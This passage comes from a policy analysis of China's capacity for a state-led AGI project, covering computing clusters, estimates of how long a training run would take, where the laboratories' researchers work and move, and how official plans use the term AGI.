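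The machines in these totals belong to companies, telecom operators, cities and universities, and officials can direct only a small part of them. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power as digital integration gains* (2026) puts the national total at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025, when a trial platform could assign jobs to about 110 exaflops, or 7 per cent. Much of the rest runs finished models for customers. 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, includes a forecast that such work will take up 85 per cent of China's AI computing power. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* reports that data centres built under a programme to move computing to western China are standing idle because their owners struggle to sell the capacity.

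Peng Cheng's Cloud Brain II and Cloud Brain III are the best documented of the four laboratories' own machines. Cloud Brain III may be only partly built.

A laboratory that needs more computing power can try to book time on a state cluster. The Beijing government (2025) promotes a 10,000-petaflop public platform for training trillion-parameter models, mainly as a service to companies. Shenzhen has a 14,000-petaflop cluster of Huawei chips. *Shenzhen Launches 10,000-Card Huawei AI Cluster to Challenge Global Compute Limits*, an article on the small business site MENA Startup Digest that cites a Shenzhen newspaper, reports that nearly 50 organisations have signed up and that customers have booked 92 per cent of the cluster's capacity. That leaves about 1,100 petaflops, little more than Cloud Brain II has.

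| Computing power | Peak, in petaflops | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Brain II | About 1,000 | Peng Cheng and tens of thousands of outside researchers |
| Cloud Brain III | Up to 16,000 (planned) | Unclear |
| Beijing public platform | 10,000 | Mainly companies |
| Shenzhen Huawei cluster | 14,000 | Nearly 50 organisations |
| National trial platform, end of 2025 | 110,000 | Many users at many sites |
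| National total, June 2026 | 2,185,000 | Everyone |

### How long a training run would take

A rule of thumb for training compute is 6 × active parameters × training tokens. The 6 is roughly the number of multiplications and additions per active parameter for each token. Processing a token takes two, because the model multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many, or four more. The rule leaves out some work, such as comparing each token with earlier ones in a long text, so it tends to underestimate compute slightly.

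Qwen3.8-Max has 95 billion active parameters. If Alibaba trained it on 30 trillion tokens, which is an assumption, the run took

6 × (95 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The time a run takes depends on its training compute, C, on the cluster's peak speed, P, and on its utilisation, u, which is the share of the peak that goes into useful calculation:

days = C / (P × u × 86,400),

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The table assumes 35 per cent utilisation. Its last column shows a hypothetical run about 30 times as large, which a project might want if it aimed to go well beyond existing models.

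| Peak speed | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 petaflops (Cloud Brain II) | About 565 days | About 45 years |
| 10,000 petaflops (Beijing platform) | About 57 days | About 4.5 years |
| 16,000 petaflops (Cloud Brain III as planned) | About 35 days | About 1,030 days |

If Cloud Brain III works as planned, Peng Cheng could train a model of Qwen3.8-Max's size in just over a month. The larger run would take nearly three years, by which time the model's design would be out of date.

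The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the computing power available to Shanghai AI Laboratory. Training Intern-S1-Pro on another 6 trillion tokens required about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take Cloud Brain II about 26 days. The laboratory must therefore have had access to a machine of that class for about a month, or a smaller one for longer, though it may have rented or borrowed it. The Qwen3.8-Max example involves more than 20 times as much computation.

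### Sugon 8000

The largest known cluster of Chinese-made accelerators is Sugon 8000, in the central city of Zhengzhou. The server maker Sugon completed it on 10 July 2026. Global Times (2026) reports that it links 100,000 accelerators. The cluster is the core node of the National Supercomputing Internet, a network built under the guidance of the science ministry. In April, when only 60,000 of the accelerators were running, ECNS's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026) described the cluster as a facility for AI in science. The wider network at the time gave universities, institutes and small companies access to more than 200,000 accelerators.

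Sugon had not published full specifications when the machine opened, according to *China acaba de reunir 100.000 aceleradores nacionales en un superclúster*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka. The best clue to its speed is an engineer's remark, reported by HK01, that it can calculate as much in one second as all of humanity could in 200 years. If 8 billion people each did one calculation per second, that would be about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the peak would be around 50 exaflops, or half a petaflop per card. This estimate is a guess based on a slogan, and the engineer did not specify a number format.

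At that speed and 35 per cent utilisation, the whole machine would finish the Qwen3.8-Max example in 11 days and the larger run in 11 months. But training one model on all the cards would be hard, because the cards would have to exchange data constantly. According to Xataka, Sugon said in July that more than 70 applications had run on 10,000 cards. On that many cards, the Qwen3.8-Max example would take nearly four months.

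Global Times (2026) lists research institutions, universities, companies and individuals as intended users, and reports that more than 20 applications have run on the full system. The projects Sugon presented in October include a model of the human brain, a simulation of the universe and a global weather forecast, according to WAM's *China unveils top 10 applications of homegrown AI supercluster* (2026). Scientific simulations like these can divide their work differently from a language model, so they do not show that a large training run could use every card.

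Any of the four laboratories could presumably apply for time, but it would have to compete with other users. Xataka's *Entrenar grandes modelos exige cada vez más hardware*, citing Chinese state media, reports that by October the cluster was close to full load and handling more than 6,000 tasks at once. That is an average of about 17 cards per task, so giving one laboratory 16,000 cards for a month would mean stopping nearly 1,000 average tasks. The central government could probably order this more easily than it could take over a private company's cluster, but it would have to give up other uses. Li Bin, the chief designer of Sugon 8000, told Global Times that the machine could serve 5 to 10 per cent of China's demand for running models. Construction has begun on a second system of this size, which would leave more capacity for those uses.

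### Huawei's Atlas 950

Huawei is trying to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them closely. It calls the result a SuperPoD, a group of cabinets that software can treat as a single computer. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a speech by a senior Huawei executive, describes the design of the Atlas 950. The full version has 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips in 160 cabinets, and Huawei planned to release it in the last quarter of 2026.

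The main difficulty is the wiring. Copper cables carry data quickly but can link only two cabinets. Optical cables reach much further but fail more often. Huawei says it redesigned the optical parts and added equipment that detects a fault within about 100 billionths of a second and switches to another path without disrupting the training software. A message between chips takes 2.1 microseconds. The chips also share one set of memory addresses, so each can read data held by another. This suits mixture-of-experts models, which often send a token to experts on several chips.

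Xu gives the peak speed as 8 exaflops in an 8-bit number format. At 35 per cent utilisation, one full system would complete the Qwen3.8-Max example in about 71 days. The machine Huawei showed in Shanghai in July was much smaller, with 1,024 chips and a peak of 1 exaflop, according to *华为昇腾950超节点真机亮相WAIC 2026，1024卡集群部署* (2026) from the Chinese news portal ifeng. In September Huawei announced that the system had entered large-scale commercial use. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports the claim but does not give the size of these systems.

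Laboratories can use the new chips by renting them instead of buying an Atlas 950. Huawei's cloud business planned to rent out Ascend 950 clusters in China from 30 September and abroad from 30 November (TechNode, *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service*, 2026). Supply is a bigger obstacle than permission. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Huawei can get enough fast memory for about 320,000 Ascend 950DT chips in 2026. Those chips would fill 39 full-size Atlas 950 systems if Huawei used them for nothing else. Epoch AI also expects most of the chips to have 96 gigabytes of memory, a third less than Huawei announced.

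### Why peak figures and card counts mislead

The same machine can have several peak speeds, because a chip works faster when it stores each number in fewer bits. The Atlas 950 reaches 8 exaflops with 8-bit numbers and 16 exaflops with 4-bit numbers. Cloud Brain III's planned speed is also 16 exaflops (16,000 petaflops), but Peng Cheng has measured Cloud Brain II with 16-bit numbers. If it did the same for Cloud Brain III, that machine would be about four times as fast as the Atlas 950 at the same precision. Very short numbers work well for running a finished model, but in training the rounding errors can build up. The national total also depends on the number format, which reports of the ministry's figure usually omit.

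Card counts are also a poor measure of computing power, because cards differ so much in speed. Xu boasted that the Atlas 950 would have 56.8 times as many accelerators as a rival Nvidia system and 6.7 times its computing power. By those figures, each Nvidia accelerator would have about eight times the computing power of one of Huawei's. Epoch AI puts the Ascend 950DT at roughly half the speed of the H100, a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The counts are also imprecise, because "10,000-card" describes any cluster with at least that many cards. Shenzhen's cluster includes 11,000 petaflops of new capacity, which would take about 14,000 chips at the speed Huawei gives for the Ascend 910C.

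The useful speed falls further because chips sit idle while they wait for data from one another. Huawei expects the full Atlas 950 to train models 17 times as fast as its previous SuperPoD, which has 384 chips. The new system has 21 times as many chips, so each would contribute about a fifth less. Waiting may not account for all of this loss, since the new chip devotes less silicon to calculation than the old one.

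Hardware failures become more frequent as a cluster grows. If each chip fails on average once every *M* hours, a cluster of *n* chips has a failure about every *M*/*n* hours. If chips lasted five years on average, 1,000 chips would have a failure every 44 hours, the Atlas 950 about every 5 hours, and 100,000 chips every 26 minutes. A training run has to save its progress often because after a failure it must go back to the last saved copy. The operators of Beijing's public platform try to predict failures, and claim that more than 99 per cent of training jobs finish.

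Software also affects how much of a chip's peak performance a developer can use. Nvidia's CUDA tools are far more mature than CANN, Huawei's equivalent, so Epoch AI thinks the real gap between the companies' chips is wider than the specifications suggest. Engineers must rewrite and tune parts of a model for Huawei's Ascend chips, which takes time they could have spent improving the model.

### What developers have trained on Chinese chips

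In June 2026 the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute announced that it had post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Huawei chips. Its partners included Huawei, the Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus and a computing platform called Shenzhicheng, according to DoNews' *华为昇腾910C芯片成功完成1.6万亿DeepSeek全参数后训练*. The team adjusted all 1.6 trillion parameters, which is much harder than training a small addition to the model. Kuai Keji calls this the first such work on Chinese chips by anyone other than the model's developer.

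The engineers split the model and its training records across about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips and tuned the routing between experts. They reached 34.9 per cent utilisation and completed more than 1,500 steps without the calculations crashing. As a test, they trained the model on 3,000 examples of turning practical problems into equations, and its score on one measure rose by more than 5 points.

This demonstration was useful but small. Each step took 27 seconds once the system was running well, so 1,500 steps would take about 11 hours. At Huawei's stated chip speed, that is roughly 10²² FLOP, or about 1/1,500 of the compute in the Qwen3.8-Max example. The demonstration supports assuming 35 per cent utilisation for a post-training job on 1,000 chips, but a pre-training run on 16,000 or more could easily fall below that. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*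 (Feng, 2026) notes that Chinese chipmakers have succeeded in running models but still struggle with training them.

Private companies have gone further, although they have published fewer details. Paul Triolo, in his part of the report by Graylin and colleagues, writes that Zhipu has trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Ascend. He does not say whether this included pre-training or how the result compared with the released model. Huawei said DeepSeek's V4 was partly trained on its chips, and DeepSeek has acknowledged using Nvidia chips (The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*). In October the speech-technology company iFlytek released Spark-X2.6, a model with 293 billion parameters, 30 billion of them active. The company says it improved the model's coding and agent skills entirely on Chinese hardware (Global Times, 2026).

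### Nvidia chips abroad

Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia chips for their most demanding work. Practitioners at the Shanghai conference in July repeatedly told Alvin Wang Graylin that Huawei's accelerators were about two generations behind the leading foreign chips. He concludes that training a frontier model still relies largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips or similar hardware, which companies access through partners outside China. Triolo writes that Moonshot has "allegedly" used Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia. Neither says how many chips were used or names a data centre, so the claims are hard to check.

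Even a modest supply of Nvidia's Blackwell chips would be valuable. About 1,200 B300s, a Blackwell model, match the peak 4-bit performance of a full Atlas 950, which has 8,192 chips. The ratio differs for the formats used in training, but a company that can rent several thousand Blackwells probably has more usable computing power than any machine Peng Cheng is known to have in regular service.

Companies have other sources. Early in 2026 the Chinese government allowed DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200, an older chip than Blackwell, though disputes over the terms of sale were still delaying H200 shipments to China in April. Alibaba has set aside 380 billion yuan for computing power and AI infrastructure, about 12 times the total investment in Shenzhen's five large research facilities, including Cloud Brain.

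### Will the state laboratories move to domestic systems first?

Triolo predicts that the first users of the Atlas 950 will be Huawei itself, state-backed cloud services, telecom operators, state-owned companies and laboratories that need an entirely domestic system. He expects developers with reliable access to Nvidia chips to wait. Moonshot and Alibaba would first use Huawei's machines to run models, and later for post-training and spare capacity. They would move their main pre-training to Huawei only after the new chips had proved reliable, or if Nvidia supplies became too risky.

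Peng Cheng fits this prediction, since it chose Huawei chips years before it had to. So does the Shenzhen team, in which public institutions took a private company's model and trained it on domestic hardware. But Triolo does not name any of the four laboratories as a likely customer, and Shanghai AI Laboratory, the strongest model builder among them, may choose differently from Peng Cheng.

The record of Huawei's earlier systems gives less support to a simple division between state and private users. By July 2026 customers had put more than 750 of the 384-chip SuperPoDs into service, and ifeng lists internet companies among the customers. Zhipu and iFlytek have also trained models on Chinese chips without waiting for state laboratories to do so first, though each had a particular reason. Zhipu is on the Entity List, and iFlytek sells to state-owned companies, hospitals and courts, where a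 fully domestic product has an advantage. DeepSeek is harder to classify because it has used both Chinese and foreign chips.

A developer's choice of chips therefore seems to depend more on its access to Nvidia than on who owns it. BAAI and Peng Cheng are also on the Entity List, which may make foreign data centre operators reluctant to serve them, so they have more reason than Moonshot to commit to Huawei. Doing so would give them experience with the chips that a fully domestic AGI project would have to use. But if the US government cut Chinese companies off from Nvidia hardware abroad, Alibaba and Moonshot would start bidding for the same Huawei machines, with larger budgets and more practice at large training runs.

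## Where do the researchers work, and where do they go?

The laboratories share many of their researchers with universities, so their papers name more people than the laboratories employ. In 2021, for example, more than a third of BAAI's team worked there part-time. DeepSeek seems to have kept the same 31 people at the centre of its research since January 2024. The state helped train many of DeepSeek's researchers, mainly through universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The state could try to move such people into a single AGI project, but it would risk breaking up the teams that make them productive.

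### Counting the staff

The available figures cover different kinds of people, so they do not give a ranking by size.

| Organisation | Figure | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| BAAI | More than 260 (2021) | More than 160 full-time researchers and engineers, and 94 part-time scholars |
| Zhejiang Lab | 2,200 (2023) | All employees |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | About 410 | Scientists in fields that MERICS considers strategic |
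| Shanghai AI Laboratory | 91 | People named in some of its technical reports |
| DeepSeek | 356 (2024–2026) | Authors of seven papers |

The BAAI figures come from the Beijing Municipal Government and are the only ones in the table that separate full-time from part-time staff. If each of the 94 part-time scholars gave BAAI one day a week, together they would do the work of about 19 full-time employees. LabIndex, the unsigned directory, puts the number of top researchers supported by BAAI's scholars plan at about 300. This may be a running total of grant holders, since the plan originally covered 100 scientists a year.

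Zhejiang Lab already had more than 2,000 employees in July 2021 (Zhejiang Lab, 2021), so its total grew little over the next two years. The lab said in an earlier recruitment notice for graduates, *之江实验室 2020校园招聘公告*, that young people with doctorates made up more than 80 per cent of its research staff.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's figure is the least useful. It comes from LLMpeople's *Shanghai AI Laboratory*, another unsigned directory, which takes names from reports on the InternLM and InternVL models. The list includes a tenured associate professor and a doctoral student at Tsinghua University, and it leaves out anyone who did not work on those reports. In August 2025 the laboratory advertised over 100 types of job for graduates, more than the number of people on the list.

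DeepSeek's author lists include people who are not researchers. Its V3 paper lists 197 people, of whom 30 worked only on labelling data and 17 on business and legal compliance. Its R1 paper names 18 of 194 people as core contributors.

### One researcher, two employers

Peng Cheng Laboratory and Peking University's Shenzhen graduate school offer joint appointments to specialists in AI for science, according to their undated recruitment call. Senior recruits choose one of the two as their formal employer and take a second post at the other. The employer provides housing and research money. Once the university has approved them as doctoral supervisors, they can take students from the two institutions' joint programme. Junior recruits start as employees of Peng Cheng and can add a university post later. After five or six years, those who pass a review can choose which institution will employ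 them.

Chai (2023) reports in *HKUST, Pengcheng Laboratory join hands for PhD programs* that Peng Cheng also agreed to train doctoral students with the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, starting that year. A doctoral student in Zhixiang Ren's lab, which applies AI to biology, is from the Southern University of Science and Technology and is also affiliated with Peng Cheng.

Joint appointments and joint doctoral programs make a laboratory look larger in publication databases. Suppose a Peng Cheng scientist with a second post at Peking University writes a paper with three joint doctoral students. A database may credit all four authors to both the laboratory and universities, although the laboratory employs only one of them. The students may do excellent research, but they also have to finish their degrees, and many will then leave. A long training run needs engineers who are available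 every day for months and remember what went wrong in earlier runs.

Even the laboratories' directors also work elsewhere. Peking University's *GAO Wen* lists the head of Peng Cheng as one of its chair professors. Tsinghua University's *Bowen Zhou* lists the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory as a professor there, with a continuing role at Frontis.ai, which he founded in 2021. It dates his directorship from April 2024, three months earlier than MERICS does. The profile also includes the laboratory's InternVL models among his research results, so the same work adds to the reputation of both institutions.

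### Departures and arrivals

The best-documented departures from the laboratories are those of BAAI's Wudao researchers. Their leader, Tang Jie, had co-founded Zhipu before the project began, so the departures were not simply a loss of scientists to industry. The researchers already had a university group and a company to return to when they joined BAAI's project.

Huang Tiejun, BAAI's chairman, regards researchers' start-ups as a by-product of BAAI's work rather than a failure, according to *Huang Tiejun* (2025), an account of a newspaper interview published by Peking University's Brain-inspired Lab. He describes BAAI's task as "doing what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do". He also calls it the "first stop" for AI researchers who want to build a career in Beijing, which implies that some of them should move on.

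People also move from companies to the laboratories. Three of the four current heads came from industry: Wang Jian of Zhejiang Lab, Zhou of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Wang Zhongyuan, the president of BAAI. According to LabIndex's *Wang Zhongyuan (王仲远)*, he was a vice president at the video company Kuaishou and had worked at Facebook and the delivery company Meituan. Below the lab heads, Conghui He, who leads research on training data at Shanghai AI Laboratory, was a senior researcher at the messaging service WeChat, according to OpenDataLab's *Faculty & Researchers*.

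The laboratories also recruit abroad. Zhejiang Lab has advertised for a *Senior Researcher / Associate Professor* on a job site for University of Texas at Austin students. The Peng Cheng call requires successful applicants who work overseas to resign and work full-time in China for at least three years. According to the Shanghai government, 31 per cent of the team at the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science, the city's other AI institute, came from overseas universities and top AI laboratories, and another 40 per cent have extensive engineering experience at large technology companies. Some of those laboratories may be in China, so the share from abroad could be below 31 per cent.

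In April 2024 a Shanghai government research centre warned that the city's leading AI researchers were too concentrated in universities and too scarce in companies, which is nearly the opposite of a drain to industry. It based this on a list of the world's 100 most influential AI scholars, 71 of them in the United States and 11 in China. The list, which Tsinghua and Zhipu compile, covers ten years of influence and so favours people who publish. An engineer who spent those years building unpublished models for a company would be unlikely to appear on it.

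### What DeepSeek's authors have in common

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) is the most detailed study of a Chinese developer's staff. Zegart and Johnston collected the names of 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers and looked them up in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications. They found profiles for 211 and a record of past employers or universities for 201. They then ordered each person's affiliations by date to see who had moved between countries.

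Of the 201 researchers, 111 (55 per cent) had worked and studied only at Chinese institutions. Just 49 had ever had an American affiliation, and 31 of those had spent only a year in the United States. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, published an update that added DeepSeek's next two major papers, bringing the number of authors to 356. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 per cent) had purely Chinese careers.

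Zegart and Johnston linked 53 of the 211 researchers to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes. Peking University, Tsinghua, Sun Yat-sen University and Nanjing University came next. All are public institutions, so DeepSeek, though a private company, depends heavily on the state to train its researchers. Alibaba's Qwen team and Moonshot may have recruited differently.

The finding about home-grown researchers is probably right, but the data have a serious weakness. Many Chinese researchers share the same name in the Latin alphabet, so a catalogue can easily mix them up. The American institutions in the study include several hospitals and the drug makers Pfizer and Amgen, and the study places one of DeepSeek's core contributors at Pharmaron, a drug research company, in Britain. Some of these people are probably namesakes. If so, the study overstates the researchers' experience abroad,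 and the share who have spent their whole careers in China is higher than it reports.

Mistakes of this kind would also inflate the researchers' publication records, which weakens another of the study's conclusions. Zegart and Johnston argue that DeepSeek's staff were more experienced than the press suggested, noting that the 31 people who contributed to all five papers had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for OpenAI's o1 report authors. This compares DeepSeek's most regular contributors with OpenAI's whole list. The median for all the DeepSeek authors was 249, lower than OpenAI's, although they did slightly better on two measures of how many well-cited papers a person has written.

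By 2026 the median for all DeepSeek authors had risen to 681. The Hoover Institution attributes part of the increase to the attention that DeepSeek's own papers received in 2025. The later number is therefore a poor measure of how experienced the researchers were when they did the work.

The update's most useful result for a national project is that all 31 regular contributors were apparently also authors of V3.2 in December 2025 and V4 in April 2026. Adding papers can only remove people from this group, and it still had 31 members after these two were added. Some may have left after doing their share of the work, since authorship does not prove current employment. Even so, this is a remarkable record for a company whose staff rivals would like to hire. BAAI's Wudao team, by contrast, was building its next model elsewhere within about a year.

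### Pay, shares, freedom and chips

Peng Cheng and Peking University offer a junior recruit at least 550,000 yuan a year before tax. An associate professor or equivalent gets at least 650,000 yuan, and a full professor at least 800,000 yuan, a little over US$110,000. Recruits who pass a further review also receive a city allowance, which is 240,000 yuan a year at junior level and 300,000 to 500,000 yuan at senior level. A full professor who passes the review could earn 1.1 to 1.3 million yuan a year, before performance pay and teaching fees. The offer also includes subsidised rental housing, which is valuable in an expensive city like Shenzhen.

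Zhejiang Lab offered its 2020 recruits a salary, bonuses for research results and a share of the money left over from contracts. It also provided free flats for senior specialists or a temporary housing subsidy. To show that it could afford this, it told applicants that the province had set aside 10 billion yuan to build the lab, but did not specify over how many years.

A start-up can offer researchers shares in itself, which a non-profit laboratory cannot. The shares may turn out to be worthless or worth far more than a professor's salary. Joint appointments partly close this gap by letting a scientist keep a public post while owning part of a company. Tang and Zhou have both combined a public post with a role in a company they founded. Such arrangements make public posts more attractive, but they can also leave a researcher with competing interests.

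State laboratories have traditionally given researchers more freedom to publish than companies have. Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun* reports that in February 2026 *Nature* published BAAI's work on predicting text, images and video with a single model. But DeepSeek had already made the cover of *Nature*, so researchers who want to publish do not have to choose a state institution. State laboratories have a larger advantage over companies that keep their best models private.

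Freedom to choose research also matters. Zhou said in July 2026 that Shanghai AI Laboratory had given young researchers a bigger role through academic committees that set scientific priorities and allocate resources. According to TV Santiago, which drew partly on the Chinese news site The Paper, he also said the laboratory supports risky projects proposed by young researchers because new generations often produce the most disruptive ideas. He did not explain who sits on the committees or how much computing power they control. Members would have real influence if their committee could assign thousands of chips for a month, but not if it only awarded small grants.

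Shanghai AI Laboratory's own job notice for students graduating in 2026 describes a more directed place. It says the laboratory sets the problems and then brings in universities, institutes and companies to work on them. It promises very large computing clusters, petabytes of data and a part in major national projects. It asks for firm believers in AGI who see conference papers as a natural result of good work, not the goal. It doesn't mention salaries or shares. Both descriptions could be accurate if young researchers choose the methods and senior staff choose the main aims.

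Promises of chips are hard to compare because researchers at both state labs and companies have to share the chips. Peng Cheng's researchers share the Cloud Brain machines with many outside users. A company may have more computing power, but it also needs chips to serve its customers. The strongest companies are still the better choice for someone who wants to train a frontier model, because they train such models repeatedly.

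### A loss or a training ground?

The laboratories are losing their best people if those who leave would have done more valuable work by staying, and BAAI's history partly supports this view. BAAI had brought together many of the scientists needed for a second large language model, but they built it with Zhipu's backing, and Zhipu gained the experience. If BAAI's purpose was to lead China in language models, losing that team was a serious failure.

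If BAAI's purpose was to help Chinese AI as a whole, the same events look much better. Zhipu's models now outperform the state laboratories' on general work. BAAI gave Zhipu's founders early experience with very large models, so it could reasonably claim a small part of that success. It is uncertain how much credit it deserves, because Tang's group at Tsinghua might have learned the same things without it.

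The Shanghai Innovation Institute, which trains doctoral students, is a clearer example of the training-ground model. According to a July 2026 state television headline on its website, it had helped start 26 companies in less than two years. The count is evidence that students and staff are expected to found companies, but it doesn't measure how many will survive.

The backgrounds of DeepSeek's researchers weaken the case that the laboratories are an essential training ground. Many came through universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which existed long before the four laboratories and train far more people. A better test would apply Zegart and Johnston's method to the laboratories themselves, for example by checking the identity of every full-time author of BAAI's 2021 papers by hand and finding out where each worked five years later. If most had gone to leading developers and used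 what they learned at BAAI, it would have a strong claim to credit. On present evidence, BAAI looks more like a place where professors and company founders met for one project than a school or an employer that lost its staff.

### Could the state put them all in one project?

The state can already bring researchers together without requiring them to give up their jobs, by offering grants, access to computers and second appointments. MERICS described Peng Cheng in 2024 as part of a "whole-of-nation" effort to arrange partnerships and pool resources for training large models. Wudao worked in much the same way. These methods work well for starting a project, but researchers who keep their old jobs can leave the project and return to them.

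A more ambitious plan would gather full-time staff in one place. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) has a building for 1,000 people, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, has compared its importance to that of "two bombs, one satellite", China's programme to build nuclear weapons and launch a satellite. Recruitment was easier for that programme, because scientists in Mao's China had almost no employers except the state, whereas an AI engineer today can choose among rich companies at home and abroad.

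The state could form a very experienced team by moving only a few dozen people from each of the leading companies. DeepSeek's 31 regular contributors, for example, are less than a tenth of its authors, and their names are public. The central government has enough power over these companies to make a request hard to refuse, and some researchers might welcome the money, the chips and the chance to serve their country.

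But each company would lose the people its work depends on. Members of the new team, after years of competing with one another, would have to agree on one design, one set of software tools and one leader. Much of what they know is specific to their old companies' code and machines, and would be less useful elsewhere. If the project failed, China could also be left with weaker versions of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which might otherwise have succeeded by different routes.

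Compulsion would also make recruitment harder. A Chinese scientist in California may accept Peng Cheng's condition of three years' full-time work because the job and its terms are clear, but would have more reason to stay away if the government could later assign them to a different project for as long as it liked. Researchers already in China might leave before they were reassigned. Those with American experience would probably find leaving easiest. In the Hoover Institution update, the 80 DeepSeek researchers with such experience are the company's most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each.

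## Does Beijing want a single AGI project?

Arguments about China's intentions often conflate three claims: that AGI is an official aim, that the state funds research towards it, and that the state is organising one central programme to build it. There is strong evidence that the state funds such research. AGI has been an official aim since March 2026, but only in one cautious and ambiguous clause of the Five-Year Plan. The plan's chapters on science and AI contain no central AGI programme, and they call for companies as well as national laboratories to lead large research tasks.

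### How official documents use the term

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) calls seminal. The opening of the Chinese text lists five priorities: learning from big data, combining different media, cooperation between people and machines, collective intelligence, and autonomous systems. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, is not among them, but it appears in a phrase about "data-driven" models and theory that the Jamestown Foundation quotes from the plan. *Chasing Artificial General Intelligence* (Tao, Han et al., 2025), a paper from the consultancy Sinolytics, classes this as a topic for exploratory research.

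A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* prefers to read the 2017 phrase in the term's broader sense, "general-purpose AI". This is plausible, since a theory of data-driven models with many uses need not involve matching human intelligence.

In October 2018 Xi Jinping led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body. According to the Jamestown Foundation, he urged scientists to explore the technology's frontiers and called it a strategic lever in international competition, but did not use the term AGI. Tao and colleagues report that a Politburo meeting in April 2023 stressed the importance of AGI for the first time, and that Guangdong and Anhui provinces issued guidelines as a result. But they concluded that as of March 2025, when they finished their research, the central government had not formally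 made AGI a policy goal.

The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) went a little further. The legislature approved it on 12 March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The *15th Five Year Plan Draft* (2026) lists technologies to encourage, including AI agents and robots, and then adds the clause 探索通用人工智能发展路径, or "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The LessWrong post quotes the same words from a version published after the vote. *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), an English report by the state news agency Xinhua, uses the term "artificial general intelligence". That gives some support to the more ambitious meaning, though a translator might have chosen the usual English equivalent.

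Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls the plan's mention of AGI the first explicit one in a major national policy document. That is true only if the 2017 phrase meant something other than AGI. Trivium suggests that "explore" may reflect doubt that building ever larger models is the only route to AGI, or reluctance to base national strategy on a disputed concept. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from Concordia AI's newsletter, similarly finds no near-term timetable and no confidence in any one method.

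The national plan also nearly repeats wording that Beijing's city government had used almost three years earlier, in May 2023, when it announced that it would explore "new paths" to 通用人工智能.

The LessWrong post argues that such a brief mention, in a document of about 140 pages, suggests that the drafters did not grasp AGI's importance. One reply was that even a brief mention matters, because officials' promotions usually depend partly on the priorities in a five-year plan. But an official could hardly show progress on "exploring paths". New companies and jobs are much easier to count, and Graylin says the state uses them, among other measures, to judge regional leaders.

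### The argument that AGI is central to Beijing's strategy

Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation makes the most detailed case that Beijing is serious about AGI. He argues that the Party wants both breakthroughs in the most advanced models, which give China control of the technology, and the use of AI throughout the economy, which brings growth and political support. In his view, these aims support each other, so Beijing could still be serious about AGI even when a policy document mostly discusses factories and hospitals.

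Johnson traces the idea from the 2017 plan and Xi's 2018 speech through local programmes that began in 2020. He thinks it reached the centre of national policy in 2025. In April, Xi told the Politburo that China had to gain the advantage in AI. In June, the industry ministry told officials to plan general models and specialised industrial models together. In August, the State Council issued its "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy. Johnson describes the result as a single, state-directed project.

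He is right that a government can pursue applications and AGI at the same time. Events since he wrote in October 2025 have partly supported him. The national plan openly used the term AGI five months later. He also expected more targets for computing power, and the industry ministry now has one for 2030.

The weakness of his argument is that he finds AGI in documents that are mainly about other things. For example, he quotes 通用人工智能 from the 2017 plan, but later writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term. He also argues that the "AI+" plan tied AGI to milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. In the State Council's Chinese text, the first two milestones are largely adoption rates for new smart devices, AI agents and similar products, of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035 China is to have entered a new stage of the "intelligent economy and intelligent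 society". The country could reach all these goals without AGI. CSET's introduction to its English translation of the plan, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), likewise emphasises adoption in virtually every industry, alongside research on various kinds of AI.

Some of Johnson's local examples fit the broader meaning of the Chinese term better. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia held a competition for applications of 通用人工智能, and more than 120 companies took part. A similar contest in Anhui attracted over 300 project teams, and some winners could get provincial subsidies if they set up there. Human-level AI did not exist in 2023, so the organisers must have meant existing models with many uses.

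Even if Johnson is right about the aim, the "project" he describes leaves product development to companies, so it is much looser than a national AGI project with one budget and one leader. In a footnote he quotes a call for an innovation system "led by enterprises", apparently from the official account of Xi's April 2025 session.

### What the state pays for

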